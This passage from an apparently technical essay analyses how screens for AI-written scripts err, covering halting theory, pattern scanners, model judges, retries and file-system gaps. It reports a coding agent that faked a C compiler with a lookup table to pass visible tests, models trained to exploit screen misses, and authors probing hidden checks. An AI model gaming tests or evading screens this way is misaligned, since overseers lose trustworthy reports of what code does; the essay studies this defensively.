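| 100 | 14 |
| 010 | 15 |
| 111 | 16 |
| 001 | Never |
| 101 | Never |

Suppose that all halting programs count equally and ε is 20%. Five of the six halting programs (83%) have halted by step 15, so the cutoff is 15. The rule misclassifies only 111, which is 17% of the halting programs. But 111 is one of three programs still running at step 15, so one in three "never halts" verdicts is wrong. The rule limits the share of halting programs that it misclassifies, but not the share of its "never halts" verdicts that are wrong. In a screen, ε therefore limits the miss rate, which is the share of harmful programs that the screen accepts.

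A complete table would make the cutoff unnecessary, but nobody can build one for a general-purpose language, because doing so would solve the halting problem. The rule therefore needs an assumption about how long programs run.

### What the assumption contributes

Suppose a halting program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping at each step. Then 99% of halting programs stop within 4,603 steps, and all but one in a million stop within 13,809, so tripling the limit makes the error rate 10,000 times smaller.

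Suppose the assumption is wrong, and the share of halting programs still running after t steps is 1/√t. The cutoff of 13,809 steps then misjudges 0.85% of halting programs, about 8,500 times the promised rate. Reducing the error to one in a million would require a cutoff of a trillion steps. Watching a single unfinished program can't show which assumption is right.

Calude and Dumitrescu reject the constant chance per step as unrealistic, because the steps of a program are not independent trials, and construct other distributions instead. In their main example, they number all programs and give program number x, if it halts after t steps, a weight proportional to 2⁻ˣ/t. Dividing by t assumes that long runs are unlikely. The factor 2⁻ˣ matters even more, because it gives the first 20 programs all but a millionth of the total weight before the division by t.

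Calude and Stay assume a similar distribution of running times. Under that assumption, a cutoff of k steps plus a constant keeps the error below 2⁻ᵏ, however long the program is. Twenty more steps therefore make the error limit about a million times smaller. The cutoff can be this short because the calculation draws the running time from the assumed distribution, separately from the program, so the result is little help in predicting when any actual program stops.

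The argument for this assumption shows that few very large numbers can be halting times, but it doesn't show that few programs run for a long time. If an N-bit program halts at step t, then "run this program and count its steps" describes t in only slightly more than N bits. Most very large numbers have no description that short, so few of them can be halting times of N-bit programs. This would be true even if every N-bit program ran for a very long time, because there are only 2ᴺ such programs and so at most 2ᴺ halting times, which is a vanishing share of all numbers.

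Calude and Stay acknowledge two practical problems with their threshold for this argument. It grows exponentially with the length of the program. A program that tests Goldbach's conjecture takes 3,484 bits on one machine, which puts the threshold above 10²⁰⁰⁰ steps. The threshold also depends on the machine. A designer could build one that starts the Goldbach test from a single bit, which would make the threshold tiny without making the conjecture any more likely to be true.

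### Estimating the cutoff from a sample

Calude and Dumitrescu (2020), in *A statistical anytime algorithm for the Halting Problem*, concede that the choice of a distribution can be rather subjective. They estimate the cutoff from data instead:

1. Choose the tolerated error ε, a smaller safety margin λ, and the acceptable risk δ that the sample is misleading.
2. Draw N = ln(1/δ) / (2λ²) halting programs at random, rounded up, and run each one until it halts.
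3. Sort the running times and use the one at position N(1 − ε + λ) as the cutoff.

The formula for N comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how much the average of N independent observations is likely to differ from the true average. With ε = 1%, λ = 0.5% and a sample of 100,000 programs, the cutoff is the 99,500th-shortest running time. The method guarantees, with 99.3% confidence, that at most 1% of halting programs run longer than this cutoff. Reducing ε to 0.1%, with λ = 0.05% and 99% confidence, requires a sample of about 9.2 million programs.

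A developer could set a screen's budget in the same way, by collecting harmful scripts and recording the step at which each first breaks the policy. The guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but new scripts must come from the same source as the sample. That condition is hard to meet even in Calude and Dumitrescu's setting. One version of their method collects as many halting programs as it can find within a feasible time, which leaves out the slow programs, whose share it is supposed to estimate.

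They also describe the cutoff as reasonably small. But their tables list sample sizes and positions in the sorted list, not running times, so the 99,500th running time could be very large.

### Errors that never become negligible

A cleverer algorithm might do better than a cutoff, but only by a limited amount. Bienvenu and colleagues consider programs without input and count all programs of up to n bits equally. An algorithm errs on a program if it gives no answer or the wrong answer about whether the program halts. They study how the share of errors changes as n grows.

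The share of programs for which an algorithm can correctly predict halting depends on the programming language, sometimes because of incidental details. For Turing machines whose tape ends on one side, this share can approach 100%, because most such machines soon run off the end of the tape. Bienvenu and colleagues avoid such cases by considering *optimal* languages. In an optimal language, the shortest program for any output is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one in any other language. For these languages, every algorithm's share of errors, even if the algorithm uses randomness, stays above some positive number once the programs are long enough.

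The proof counts halting programs. Let H(n) be the number of programs of up to n bits that halt.

1. Anyone who knows n and H(n) can run all these programs side by side until H(n) of them have halted. The others never will.
2. That person can then list everything the halting programs print and pick the first text that isn't on the list. No program of up to n bits prints this text. A description of H(n) must therefore take about n bits, because a much shorter one would give a program of fewer than n bits that prints the text.
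3. Now suppose that an algorithm errs on at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ programs. Wait until it has answered for all but that many, and count its "halts" answers. The count differs from H(n) by at most a small multiple of 2ⁿ⁻ᵈ, so it takes only about n − d bits to write down the correction.
4. The algorithm, the number d and the correction together describe H(n), so they must take up about n bits. This is impossible if d is much larger than the length of the algorithm.

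For example, suppose n is 1,000 and an algorithm errs on only one program in 2¹⁰⁰. The correction then takes about 900 bits. If the algorithm took only 50 bits, the whole description would be too short.

This limit can be extremely weak. For an algorithm of 10,000 bits, the proof doesn't rule out an error share of about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bienvenu and colleagues also prove a limit that is the same for every algorithm, but it applies only at infinitely many program lengths, not all. They find these lengths by encoding the algorithm in the binary digits of the length itself, so for an algorithm of 10,000 bits, the programs would be more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ bits long. For any chosen error share, some algorithm stays below it at infinitely many other lengths.

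### Sound screens and random programs

Bienvenu and colleagues also consider algorithms that never give a wrong answer but may leave programs undecided. In some optimal languages, such an algorithm can make the undecided share as small as desired at infinitely many program lengths. This is impossible in an *effectively optimal* language, where a translator that always finishes can turn any program from another language into an equivalent one at most a fixed number of bits longer.

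The proof follows one that the computer scientist Nancy Lynch published in 1974. A text is *compressible* if some program less than half as long prints it. Very few texts are compressible, but an error-free algorithm can confirm only finitely many texts as incompressible. Otherwise a short program could find the first confirmed text of more than a million bits and print it, which would make that text compressible.

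For every text x, there is a program that searches for a compressed version of x and halts if it finds one. For nearly every x, this program runs forever, but an error-free algorithm can confirm this for only finitely many x. Each program is at most a fixed number of bits longer than its x, so these programs make up at least some fixed share of all programs.

The argument also applies to screening. Suppose each program deletes /home/ana/notes.tmp if its search succeeds. Nearly all of these programs are safe, but a sound screen can accept only finitely many. A sound screen for such a language therefore raises false alarms on a fixed share of all programs, not only on contrived ones like Q, which contains a copy of the screen.

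These results are compatible with the cutoff rule because the two groups measure errors differently. Calude and his co-authors use one fixed distribution, and any fixed distribution puts nearly all its weight on finitely many programs, which a large enough cutoff or table can classify correctly. Bienvenu and colleagues count all programs of up to n bits equally and let n grow, so the weight keeps shifting to longer programs. The same algorithm can have an error of 0.1% by the first measure and a much larger one by the second.

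Neither measure describes the scripts that language models write, which are short, resemble code people have written before, and usually do something useful. Finding out how often a screen misclassifies these scripts requires experiments.

### Pattern scanners

A *pattern scanner* compares code with a list of known mistakes. Chennabasappa and colleagues describe one called CodeShield, which Meta uses in its own products. Some of its rules are regular expressions, which specify sequences of characters. Others are for Semgrep, which matches patterns against the structure of the code. CodeShield covers eight programming languages. Speed is not a problem, since its first stage takes about 60 milliseconds and its second about 300.

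In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to filter a list of customers by email domain. The agent finds a popular piece of code online that pastes the user's text straight into a database query. This is a security hole, because somebody could enter text that the database would execute as a command. CodeShield rejects the code, and the agent revises it until the scanner finds nothing wrong. (A miss rate measured on single attempts does not apply to such a loop.)

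Meta's researchers published error rates for the detector behind CodeShield in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). They labelled 50 pieces of model-written code per language by hand and compared their labels with the detector's flags. The detector's *precision* was 96%, meaning 96% of the pieces it flagged were insecure. Its *recall* was 79%, meaning it flagged 79% of the insecure pieces and missed 21%. The paper warns that CodeShield is "not a panacea".

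The sample was small. The detector covered seven languages at the time, which implies about 350 pieces of code. If half of them were insecure, chance alone could easily put the measured recall anywhere between 73% and 85%.

The choice of test programs matters far more. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* reports that static analysers flagged 80.0% to 93.8% of the insecure programs in a benchmark called RiskyPy, compared with the 5% mentioned earlier for another benchmark. But RiskyPy's tasks were selected to be ones whose solutions the analysers tend to flag. The analysers also flagged many of its secure programs, so a flag identified insecure programs hardly better than chance. A language model labelled which programs were secure, so some of the analysers' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

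These tests all concern weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Version A of the clean-up script, which deletes every .tmp file on a list, may have no such weakness and still delete the wrong file. A rule that flagged every deletion would catch this script, but would also flag all other clean-up scripts. A recall of 79% for insecure code therefore doesn't indicate how many violations of the /work policy a scanner would catch.

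### Rules for the syntax tree

A *syntax tree* represents a program as nested parts, such as a loop that contains a condition that contains a function call. Checks on the tree can refer to these parts directly, regardless of the spacing or names in the code. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) used 29 such checks on Python programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to control a simulated steel mill. Each program decides how much thinner to roll a slab in each pass, how long to wait between passes and how fast to roll. The checks test, for example, whether a program guards its divisions and returns a result on every path.

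The checks are the first layer of an audit that also includes interval analysis, a list of 11 required properties, proofs by a solver and tests on 207 inputs. The whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. The audit found no serious faults in the 174 programs, and the solver proved that none would ever roll a slab thinner than its target.

Even so, the program with the highest score in the original search got stuck on 5 of 42 unusual jobs. In one of these, it had to reduce a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm. At 5.400015 mm, the slab still needed a reduction of 3.400015 mm, slightly more than the 3.4 mm the mill allowed in one pass. The program therefore skipped its finishing step and requested a 0.5 mm reduction. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness didn't change, and the program repeated the request until the run ended. None of the 11 properties requires the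 program to make progress.

This failure shows why multiplying miss rates can be misleading. Five layers that each missed 20% of faults independently would together miss only about 0.03%, but here all five missed the same fault for the same reason.

When Siboni and colleagues ran the audit software on all the programs, they found faults in the software itself. Wrong assumptions about which actions the mill allows had made 22 programs appear to break a rule. A translation error had also led the solver to "prove" that 63 programs never roll off less from a thicker slab. After the correction, the solver could prove this for none of the 174 programs, and random tests found violations in 13. A proof from a faulty tool looks like a real one, so developers have to check the tool's answers against independent evidence. This is a good reason to measure the error rate even of a screen that is supposed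 to have no misses.

### Language models as judges

A screen can also ask a language model whether a program is safe. The best evidence on how well this works concerns termination. Sultan and colleagues gave five models the 2,328 C programs of the 2025 SV-COMP termination category, about two-thirds of which finish on every input. The models had to answer whether each program always finishes and, if they answered no, supply a *witness*, a graph that traces an infinite run.

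Each model gave 20 answers per program, which were scored under the contest's rules, and these penalize wrong answers heavily. In one version of the test, a verdict counted only if ten randomly chosen answers agreed, and otherwise the result was "unknown". Under this rule, GPT-5 scored 3,520 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only PROTON, the tool that had won the category. Requiring agreement raised weaker models' scores sharply. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from 225 points with single answers to 2,895 with unanimous ones. GPT-5's answers were so consistent that only 3% of the programs were marked "unknown".

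The models were much worse at supporting their verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly found that a program didn't terminate, a checker accepted its witness only 41.4% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 40.7%. Formatting errors caused few of the rejections. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid witness 80% of the time, so program length and complexity probably explain much of the gap. Overall scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that do several things at once.

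A screen for termination would accept a program if the model answered "always finishes", but Sultan and colleagues asked for no evidence with that verdict, so a user could rely only on the model's record. GPT-5's record was good. Counting each answer separately, its answers were wrong or missing for roughly 2% to 3% of the programs. The results probably don't come from memorised solutions, since renaming functions and variables made no difference.

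Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But a measured error rate applies only to one version of the judging model and to the programs it judged. Developers have to repeat the measurement when they replace either that model or the model that writes the code.

The measurement must also match the way the screen will run. PromptGuard, another part of LlamaFirewall, is a small language model that checks the text an agent receives for attempts to hijack the agent. Many evaluations summarise such a classifier by its *AUC*, the probability that it gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless text. On English texts, Chennabasappa and colleagues report similar AUCs for the first version (0.987) and the larger model of the second (0.98). But with the threshold set so that each flagged 1% of harmless texts, the first version caught 21.2% of the attacks and the second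 caught 97.5%. The test set was Meta's own and isn't public.

### When harmful scripts are rare

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a coding agent writes 100,000 scripts, 100 of them harmful, and a screen misses 20% of the harmful scripts and flags 1% of the safe ones. The screen catches 80 harmful scripts and lets 20 through. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe scripts, so only 80 of its 1,079 flags, or about 7%, are correct.

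With the same two error rates, the share of correct flags depends heavily on how common harmful scripts are:

| Harmful scripts per 100,000 | Caught | Missed | Safe scripts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 999 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 990 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 900 | 90% |

CodeShield's precision of 96% applies only where insecure code is as common as it was in Meta's sample. If half of that sample was insecure, the detector flagged about 3.3% of the secure pieces. At that rate, in a collection with one insecure piece per thousand, only about 2% of the pieces it flagged would be insecure.

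People may stop taking flags seriously if 93 in 100 are wrong. Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten permission requests. A user who approved flagged scripts that often, regardless of their content, would block fewer than eight of the 80 harmful scripts that the screen flagged.

In this example, the screen still reduces the share of harmful scripts from one in 1,000 to about one in 5,000 among those it accepts. Whether that is enough depends on the alternative. Suppose that a sound screen would let no harmful script through but would flag 41% of the safe ones, as CPAchecker would have done on the contest's C programs. It would prevent the 20 misses but add 39,960 false alarms, or about 2,000 per miss. If each false alarm takes a user one minute, the sound screen is worth using only if the average miss does more harm than the loss of 33 hours of work. Losing a company's customer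 records would be that harmful, unlike losing a few temporary files.

This calculation uses the average harm from a miss, which a single disaster can dominate. It also requires a reliable estimate of the miss rate, and low miss rates are hard to establish. If a screen catches all n harmful test scripts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). After a perfect result on 300 scripts, for example, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need to test about 30,000 harmful scripts without a miss.

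Few developers have that many real examples. They could look for misses among the scripts the screen accepted in everyday use, but in the example above they would have to examine about 5,000 of them to find one miss. Developers therefore mostly rely on purpose-built test sets, which may be as unrepresentative as RiskyPy.

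## Does it matter that the author can try again?

The error rates in the previous section come from fixed sets of programs, each of which the screen judges once. But when a screen flags a coding agent's script, the agent usually finds out, often with a reason, and writes another version. The difference between a screen with a low measured error rate and a sound screen is greatest in this setting, because a small chance of a miss can add up over many attempts, and a sound screen has no chance of a miss.

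### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has misread a request, so every script it writes deletes files outside /work. Suppose also that the screen has a 1% chance of missing each script, independently of the others. The chance that it flags all n scripts is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 100 scripts, that is 63%.

Retries help with false alarms. If the screen has a 30% chance of flagging each safe version, it flags five independent versions in a row only 0.24% of the time.

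| Attempts | At least one harmful version passes (1% misses) | At least one harmful version passes (no misses) | Every safe version flagged (30% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 2% | 0 | 9% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0 | 0.24% |
| 20 | 18% | 0 | Below one in a billion |
| 100 | 63% | 0 | Practically 0 |

If the total risk over 100 attempts is to stay at 1%, the screen can miss only about one harmful script in 10,000. As the previous section showed, a developer would need about 30,000 harmful test scripts to show that the miss rate is that low.

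The earlier 63% applies only if every version is harmful. Suppose instead that random slips make 10% of the model's versions harmful, and the screen has the same error rates. Each attempt then has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and accepted, and a 63% chance of being safe and accepted. If the model keeps trying until the screen accepts a version, that version has about a 0.16% chance of being harmful, whether it takes two attempts or 20. Retries therefore matter little when the harm comes from occasional slips, but a great deal when the model is trying to cause it.

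### Why attempts are not independent

Successive versions come from the same model and the same request and usually share most of their text, so the risk can be much smaller than the table suggests. For example, the screen might always miss one kind of harmful script, which makes up 1% of the total, and always catch the rest. A hundred attempts at the same kind of script would then carry the same 1% risk as one.

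Feedback can also increase the risk. Suppose the chance of a miss starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after each flag, because the model learns what triggers the screen. After ten attempts, the chance that a harmful version has passed is 43%, compared with 10% for independent attempts at a constant 1%.

The same is true of false alarms. If the analyser can't handle a loop that all five safe versions contain, it flags all five, and the 30% doesn't change. But if the verdict identifies the problem, the next version may be certain to pass, for example because the model adds the /work check. Developers of eBPF programs make such changes by hand, and Jia and colleagues found 72 of them.

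Models can also keep failing when they retry. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, a 2025 study of loop invariants, found that models repaired at most 16% of incorrect invariants, even when given the variable values that caused the failure. In one case, the model fixed each counterexample in turn until it returned to its earlier wrong answers. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned from the Dafny verifier's feedback and had four attempts per task. It rarely succeeded after a failed attempt, and it often responded to an error with an almost empty edit.

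### Repair from a checker's feedback

The best results come from models that receive precise errors from a verifier. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForge*, asked GPT-5.5 to write Dafny programs with proofs for 178 tasks. After each failure, their software sorted the error into one of four types, such as a missing invariant, and requested a matching repair. The model had five attempts:

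| Attempt | Tasks still open | Accepted on this attempt | Share of open tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 127 | 71% |
| 2 | 51 | 21 | 41% |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| 5 | 17 | 2 | 12% |

Repair raised the share of accepted programs from 71.3% to 91.6%. If every attempt had succeeded 71% of the time, fewer than one task would have been left without an accepted program, but 15 were. Easy tasks are solved early, so later attempts are mostly at hard ones.

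Retries on eBPF programs show a similar pattern. In the repair test from the section on the Linux kernel, Zheng and colleagues also allowed one retry. With the verifier's log, Qwen3.6 27B fixed 22 of 75 programs on the first attempt and 8 more on the retry. If the retry had worked as often as the first attempt, it would have fixed about 16 of the remaining 53.

Some models gain much more from feedback than others. In *AlgoVeri*, the comparison of 77 algorithms in three languages, Zhao and colleagues allowed 15 rounds of repair. Gemini 3 Flash nearly tripled its acceptance rate in Dafny, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, stopped improving after about three rounds. For GPT-OSS, repairing a program worked no better than starting over the same number of times. Ten separate series of attempts raised its acceptance rate from 21% to 44%. If the series had been independent and all tasks equally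 hard, the rate would have reached 91%.

Feedback from ordinary static analysers is less useful. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the model o3-mini repaired Python programs that had failed when they ran. On one set of data-science tasks, 76.8% of GPT-4's programs ran without an error before repair. Repair raised this to 85.3% when o3-mini worked without an analyser, but only to 82.1% when it also received a report from the analyser Pyright. The share of correct programs rose only slightly, from 47.7% to at most 49.3%. Both models are now old, and the analysers helped slightly on another set of tasks.

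*Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) gave five models three rounds of feedback and found that the first one or two produced most of the improvement in security. *Detect Repair Verify for Securing LLM Generated Code* (2026) found that two rounds fixed more security faults than one. When repair still failed, the model had usually changed the wrong part of the code. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found such repairs most trustworthy for single files and least trustworthy for whole projects.

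### Passing the check without doing the task

An accepted program may have improved only in what the checker measures. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 large programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see and run tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The specification already required these combinations to work, so a program that met it would pass both sets.

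One task was to write a compiler for C. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The search software around the agent made the problem worse by selecting the lookup table over a real compiler that the agent had written earlier in the same run. The compiler had 7,900 lines and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the lookup table had a higher visible score. Choosing the best-scoring of many attempts can therefore favour a fake even if the agent rarely produces one.

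Deliberate tricks of this kind were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores didn't disappear with more attempts, and the worst cases often got worse. An earlier study in the appendix measured this on routines for graphics processors. The share of routines that improved on the visible measure was higher than the share that improved in realistic use, by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 points after 100.

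Adding harder visible tests reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler.

These tests measure whether a program works, not whether it is harmful. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, studied something closer to a screen. They asked GPT-5-Nano to revise short programs ten times, and the static analyser Semgrep rejected any revision in which it detected a new vulnerability. By Semgrep's count, no program became less secure. But a language model that reviewed the final versions found new security weaknesses in 20.8% of them, compared with 12.5% without the analyser. In one case, GPT-5-Nano was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that validated user input, and Semgrep had no rule to detect that the check was missing.

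The increase from 12.5% to 20.8% is weak evidence that the analyser did harm. The percentages fit 96 series of revisions per method, so the increase is probably from 12 series to 20. That difference could be chance, and the reviewing model may also have been wrong. The result does show that the analyser can give a perfect score even when there are a considerable number of new weaknesses.

A verifier with a sound logic can also accept solutions that don't meet the task's requirements. In *AlgoVeri*, Dafny accepted Gemini 3 Flash's solutions to 55.8% of the tasks, but a language-model judge rated only 40.3% as matching the task description. Some solutions used a simpler algorithm, and others assumed a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. A screen can forbid such assumptions, but as with vacuous specifications, it can't enforce an unwritten requirement.

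### Three kinds of author

How far a guarantee holds under retries depends on how the author relates to the screen. Many authors are indifferent to it, meaning that they are models that were not trained on the screen's verdicts and that try to write the script the user wants. For such a model, a measured error rate remains useful if the developer measured it on similar scripts, including rewritten ones. A sound screen's guarantee holds without new measurement. The main danger is that the model misreads the request, because every version may then contain the same harmful step.

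Training against the screen's verdicts is different because it rewards whatever the screen accepts. If a screen misses one in 10,000 harmful scripts and the model writes a million harmful scripts during training, the screen accepts about 100 of them. Training makes scripts like these more common, so the original miss rate no longer applies. *SpecBench* cites a benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

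Training the author to pass a sound screen can't reward it for violating the policy, because a sound screen rejects every script that does. The training can still make the scripts useless, since an empty script satisfies any policy that only forbids things. The reward must therefore also depend on whether the script does its job. If the screen's code has a bug that lets harmful scripts through, the author may learn to exploit it.

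A measured miss rate gives almost no assurance against an author who is trying to defeat the screen, because that author's scripts aren't a random sample of harmful ones. Soundness still holds in principle, but the author will look for mistakes in the screen like those in the eBPF verifier, and each attempt is another chance to find one.

### Limits, hidden checks and records

Limiting the number of attempts keeps most of the benefit of retries while removing much of the risk. In *SkillForge*, 83.1% of the programs passed within two attempts, and three more attempts added only 8.5 percentage points. In the earlier table, the chance of a miss more than doubles when the limit rises from two attempts to five. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) recommends that a person review the code after at most three rounds by the model alone.

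The limit on attempts has to cover all attempts at the same task, or the author can reset it by starting a new session. *VeruSteer* (2026), a repair system for Verus, counts a round even if it leaves the program unchanged. A limit does not help if the author has a copy of the screen and can test versions in private.

Hidden checks make it harder to write a program just to pass the check. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating by coding agents, withholds a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agent. According to *SpecBench*, however, language-model judges detected cheating better than the withheld tests did.

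An author who keeps learning a hidden check's verdicts can gradually work out what it looks for, since twenty verdicts of "accept" or "flag" can distinguish about a million possibilities. A developer can avoid this by applying the hidden check to a sample of accepted programs and not showing the author the results. A sound screen doesn't depend on secrecy, so its developer can publish it and explain every flag.

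Records of flagged versions are valuable because a series of flags can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose one task in 1,000 leads to harmful scripts, and the screen has the error rates from the first table. After one flag, the chance that the task is harmful is about 0.3%. After five flags in a row, it is 28% if the attempts are independent. If the same awkward loop caused all five flags, the last four add almost no evidence. A reviewer should therefore compare the accepted version with the flagged ones to see what changed. The change is reassuring if it adds a check before the deletion, rather than just writing the same deletion differently.

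### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies measures how often a harmful program passes a screen as the number of attempts grows. An experiment could measure this with several hundred tasks under the /work policy, half where the natural reading of the request would lead to a deletion outside /work and half where a safe script would be enough.

The same model would attempt every task against each of three screens: a pattern scanner, a language-model judge and a sound analyser that flags by default. It would have up to 100 attempts per task. It would receive no verdicts in one condition, only "accept" or "flag" in another, and the full reason in a third. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with a model trained against each screen, and with people whose job is to get a harmful script through.

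The researchers would need evidence independent of the screens to find out which accepted scripts were harmful. They could run each accepted script on many inputs in a sealed copy of the file system and have people read the code. They would then plot results for each screen after 1, 5, 20 and 100 attempts, showing the share of harmful tasks in which a harmful script had passed and the share of safe tasks in which no safe script had passed.

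If the scanner's miss curve stayed nearly flat, even for the trained model, a rate measured on single attempts would be good enough for coding agents. If it rose at least as fast as 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ, where m is the miss rate on a single attempt and n is the number of attempts, developers would need a sound screen or a strict limit on attempts. The sound analyser's curve should stay at zero, and any miss would mean there was a bug or a false assumption. The other curve, of more interest to the sound analyser's critics, would show how many safe tasks still had no accepted script after 100 attempts.

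## Is the program checked the program that runs?

A sound screen can miss a harmful script if its model of the machine is wrong. Critics consider this the main weakness of verification, because the environment a script runs in is much harder to describe than the script's text.

Developers can address a gap between the screen and the real run in three ways. A *wider model* covers more of the conditions the script might meet. A *frozen environment* ensures that the real run meets the conditions the screen examined. A *run-time check* tests a condition just before the operation that depends on it. The one that causes the fewest false alarms depends on the gap.

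### Inputs and settings

This version of the clean-up script gets its directory from a setting on the user's computer:

```
folder = setting("CLEAN_DIR", default = "/work")
for name in files_in(folder):
    if name ends with ".tmp":
        delete(folder + "/" + name)
```

The test machine doesn't set CLEAN_DIR, so every simulated deletion is in /work. On Ana's computer, another program has set CLEAN_DIR to /home/ana, so the real run deletes her notes.

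A wider model would treat the setting as unknown, so the screen would flag the script on every computer, including those where the setting is absent and the script does no damage. Freezing the setting works better here. The surrounding software reads it once and gives the same value to the screen and the script. This adds no false alarms, but it covers only the inputs that the developer thought of.

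Developers easily forget that a program's behavior can depend on the file system. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an article from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tool that crashed on one user's files. Claude misdiagnosed a recursive function as the cause and rewrote it, which stopped the crash but left the tool's output empty. The actual cause was two file names that differed only in a capital letter, which macOS treats as the same name by default. /Work and /work are the same directory on such a computer, so a screen that allows deletions only in /work and compares paths letter by letter would flag a safe script that deletes /Work/a.tmp.

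Some screens analyse a translation of the program, which may behave differently from the original. Trail of Bits asked three leading models to translate into Python a C function that adds 1 to a number. All three wrote `n + 1`, which looks the same. But Python integers can grow without limit, whereas C doesn't define what happens when a signed integer overflows.

### Links and files that change after the check

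A *symbolic link* is an entry in the file system that redirects to another path. Suppose /work/old is a link to /home/ana, and the script contains this line:

```
delete("/work/old/notes.tmp")
```

The path starts with /work/, so it passes a check of its text, but the line deletes /home/ana/notes.tmp.

If the model assumed that any directory could be a link, the screen would have to flag most scripts that clean subdirectories. A screen that can read the disk can instead check which directories are links and flag only the scripts that follow one out of /work. The result is reliable only as long as the disk stays the same. If /work/old is an ordinary directory when the screen examines it, another program can still replace it with a link before the script runs.

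Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 tasks for AI agents, such as managing a calendar or a bank account. They judged that in 56 of the tasks, one step might read information that a later step assumes is unchanged. These are only opportunities for an attack, since something else would have to change the information between the two steps. By merging pairs of steps, they cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds. That makes an accidental change much less likely, but a program that keeps swapping the directory for a link could still succeed. Few researchers have studied the problem in agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists two papers, one of which found it in ten open-source browser agents.

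A run-time check closes the gap if the check and the deletion are one indivisible operation. Operating-system confinement does this, because the kernel tests the location it has actually reached. This adds no false alarms, since programs can still follow links from one part of /work to another.

### Code that arrives later

The next version installs an imaginary package that looks for old files:

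```
install("tidy-names")              # newest version
import tidy_names
for name in tidy_names.old_files("/work"):
    delete(name)
```

The screen can't examine a version of a package released after the check. Even the current version may require many other packages. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave three coding agents 50 tasks in each of four languages and asked for a complete list of packages with exact versions. For JavaScript, the final installation had on average 11.4 times as many packages as the agent's first list, and about 62% of the packages that the programs loaded weren't on that list. The gap was much smaller for Python, where the final installation had about twice as many packages as the agents had listed.

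When Vangala and Malik gave Claude Code the same tasks three times, its list of packages also changed at least once for every task. A reviewer who approves the packages for one version of a script may therefore have to review them again for the next.

The natural remedy is to freeze the packages. The surrounding software downloads them before the screen runs, and the screen and the script then use the same files. But the screen must now analyze the packages' code too, which may turn a ten-line script into a program of many thousands of lines. The screen is much more likely to reach no verdict on a program that long, and so to flag it. A list of approved packages avoids that analysis, but the screen then flags safe scripts that use any other package.

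A script can also run code that it reads or creates along the way:

```
rule = read_text("/work/rule.txt")
run_as_code(rule)
```

If the model allows the file to contain any text, the screen must flag this script even when the file contains a harmless rule. As with a program that modifies itself, the software can avoid that false alarm by pausing the script and screening the new text before it runs. Each new piece of code then needs its own time budget, and a flag at this point leaves the script's job half-finished.

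### Clocks and networks

Suppose the script gets its list of old files from a company's server:

```
for name in ask_server("old files"):
    delete(name)
```

During the simulation, the server returns ten names in /work. An hour later, it returns /home/ana/notes.tmp.

A simulation without a network connection reveals even less. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) ran Sublist3r, a tool that queries search engines, without a connection. Its requests failed, so the code that handles successful replies never ran. Static analysis can also miss delayed behaviour. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (Samhi, Just and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 analysers on Scylla, malware that uses Android's job scheduler to start its harmful part only under certain conditions. Only four found a route to the code that triggers the harmful part.

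The software can record the time and the server's replies during the simulation and give the script the same values in the real run. This adds no false alarms, but the script then works with old information, and the method fails for a script that has to place an order. Alternatively, a wider model can allow for any time and any reply. The screen then flags scripts that rely on the server being trustworthy, but their authors can fix this by adding the /work condition. If links are ruled out, the fixed script is safe whatever the server returns.

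### Scripts that are harmful only together

The first of these scripts creates a link, and the second cleans a directory:

```
# Script 1
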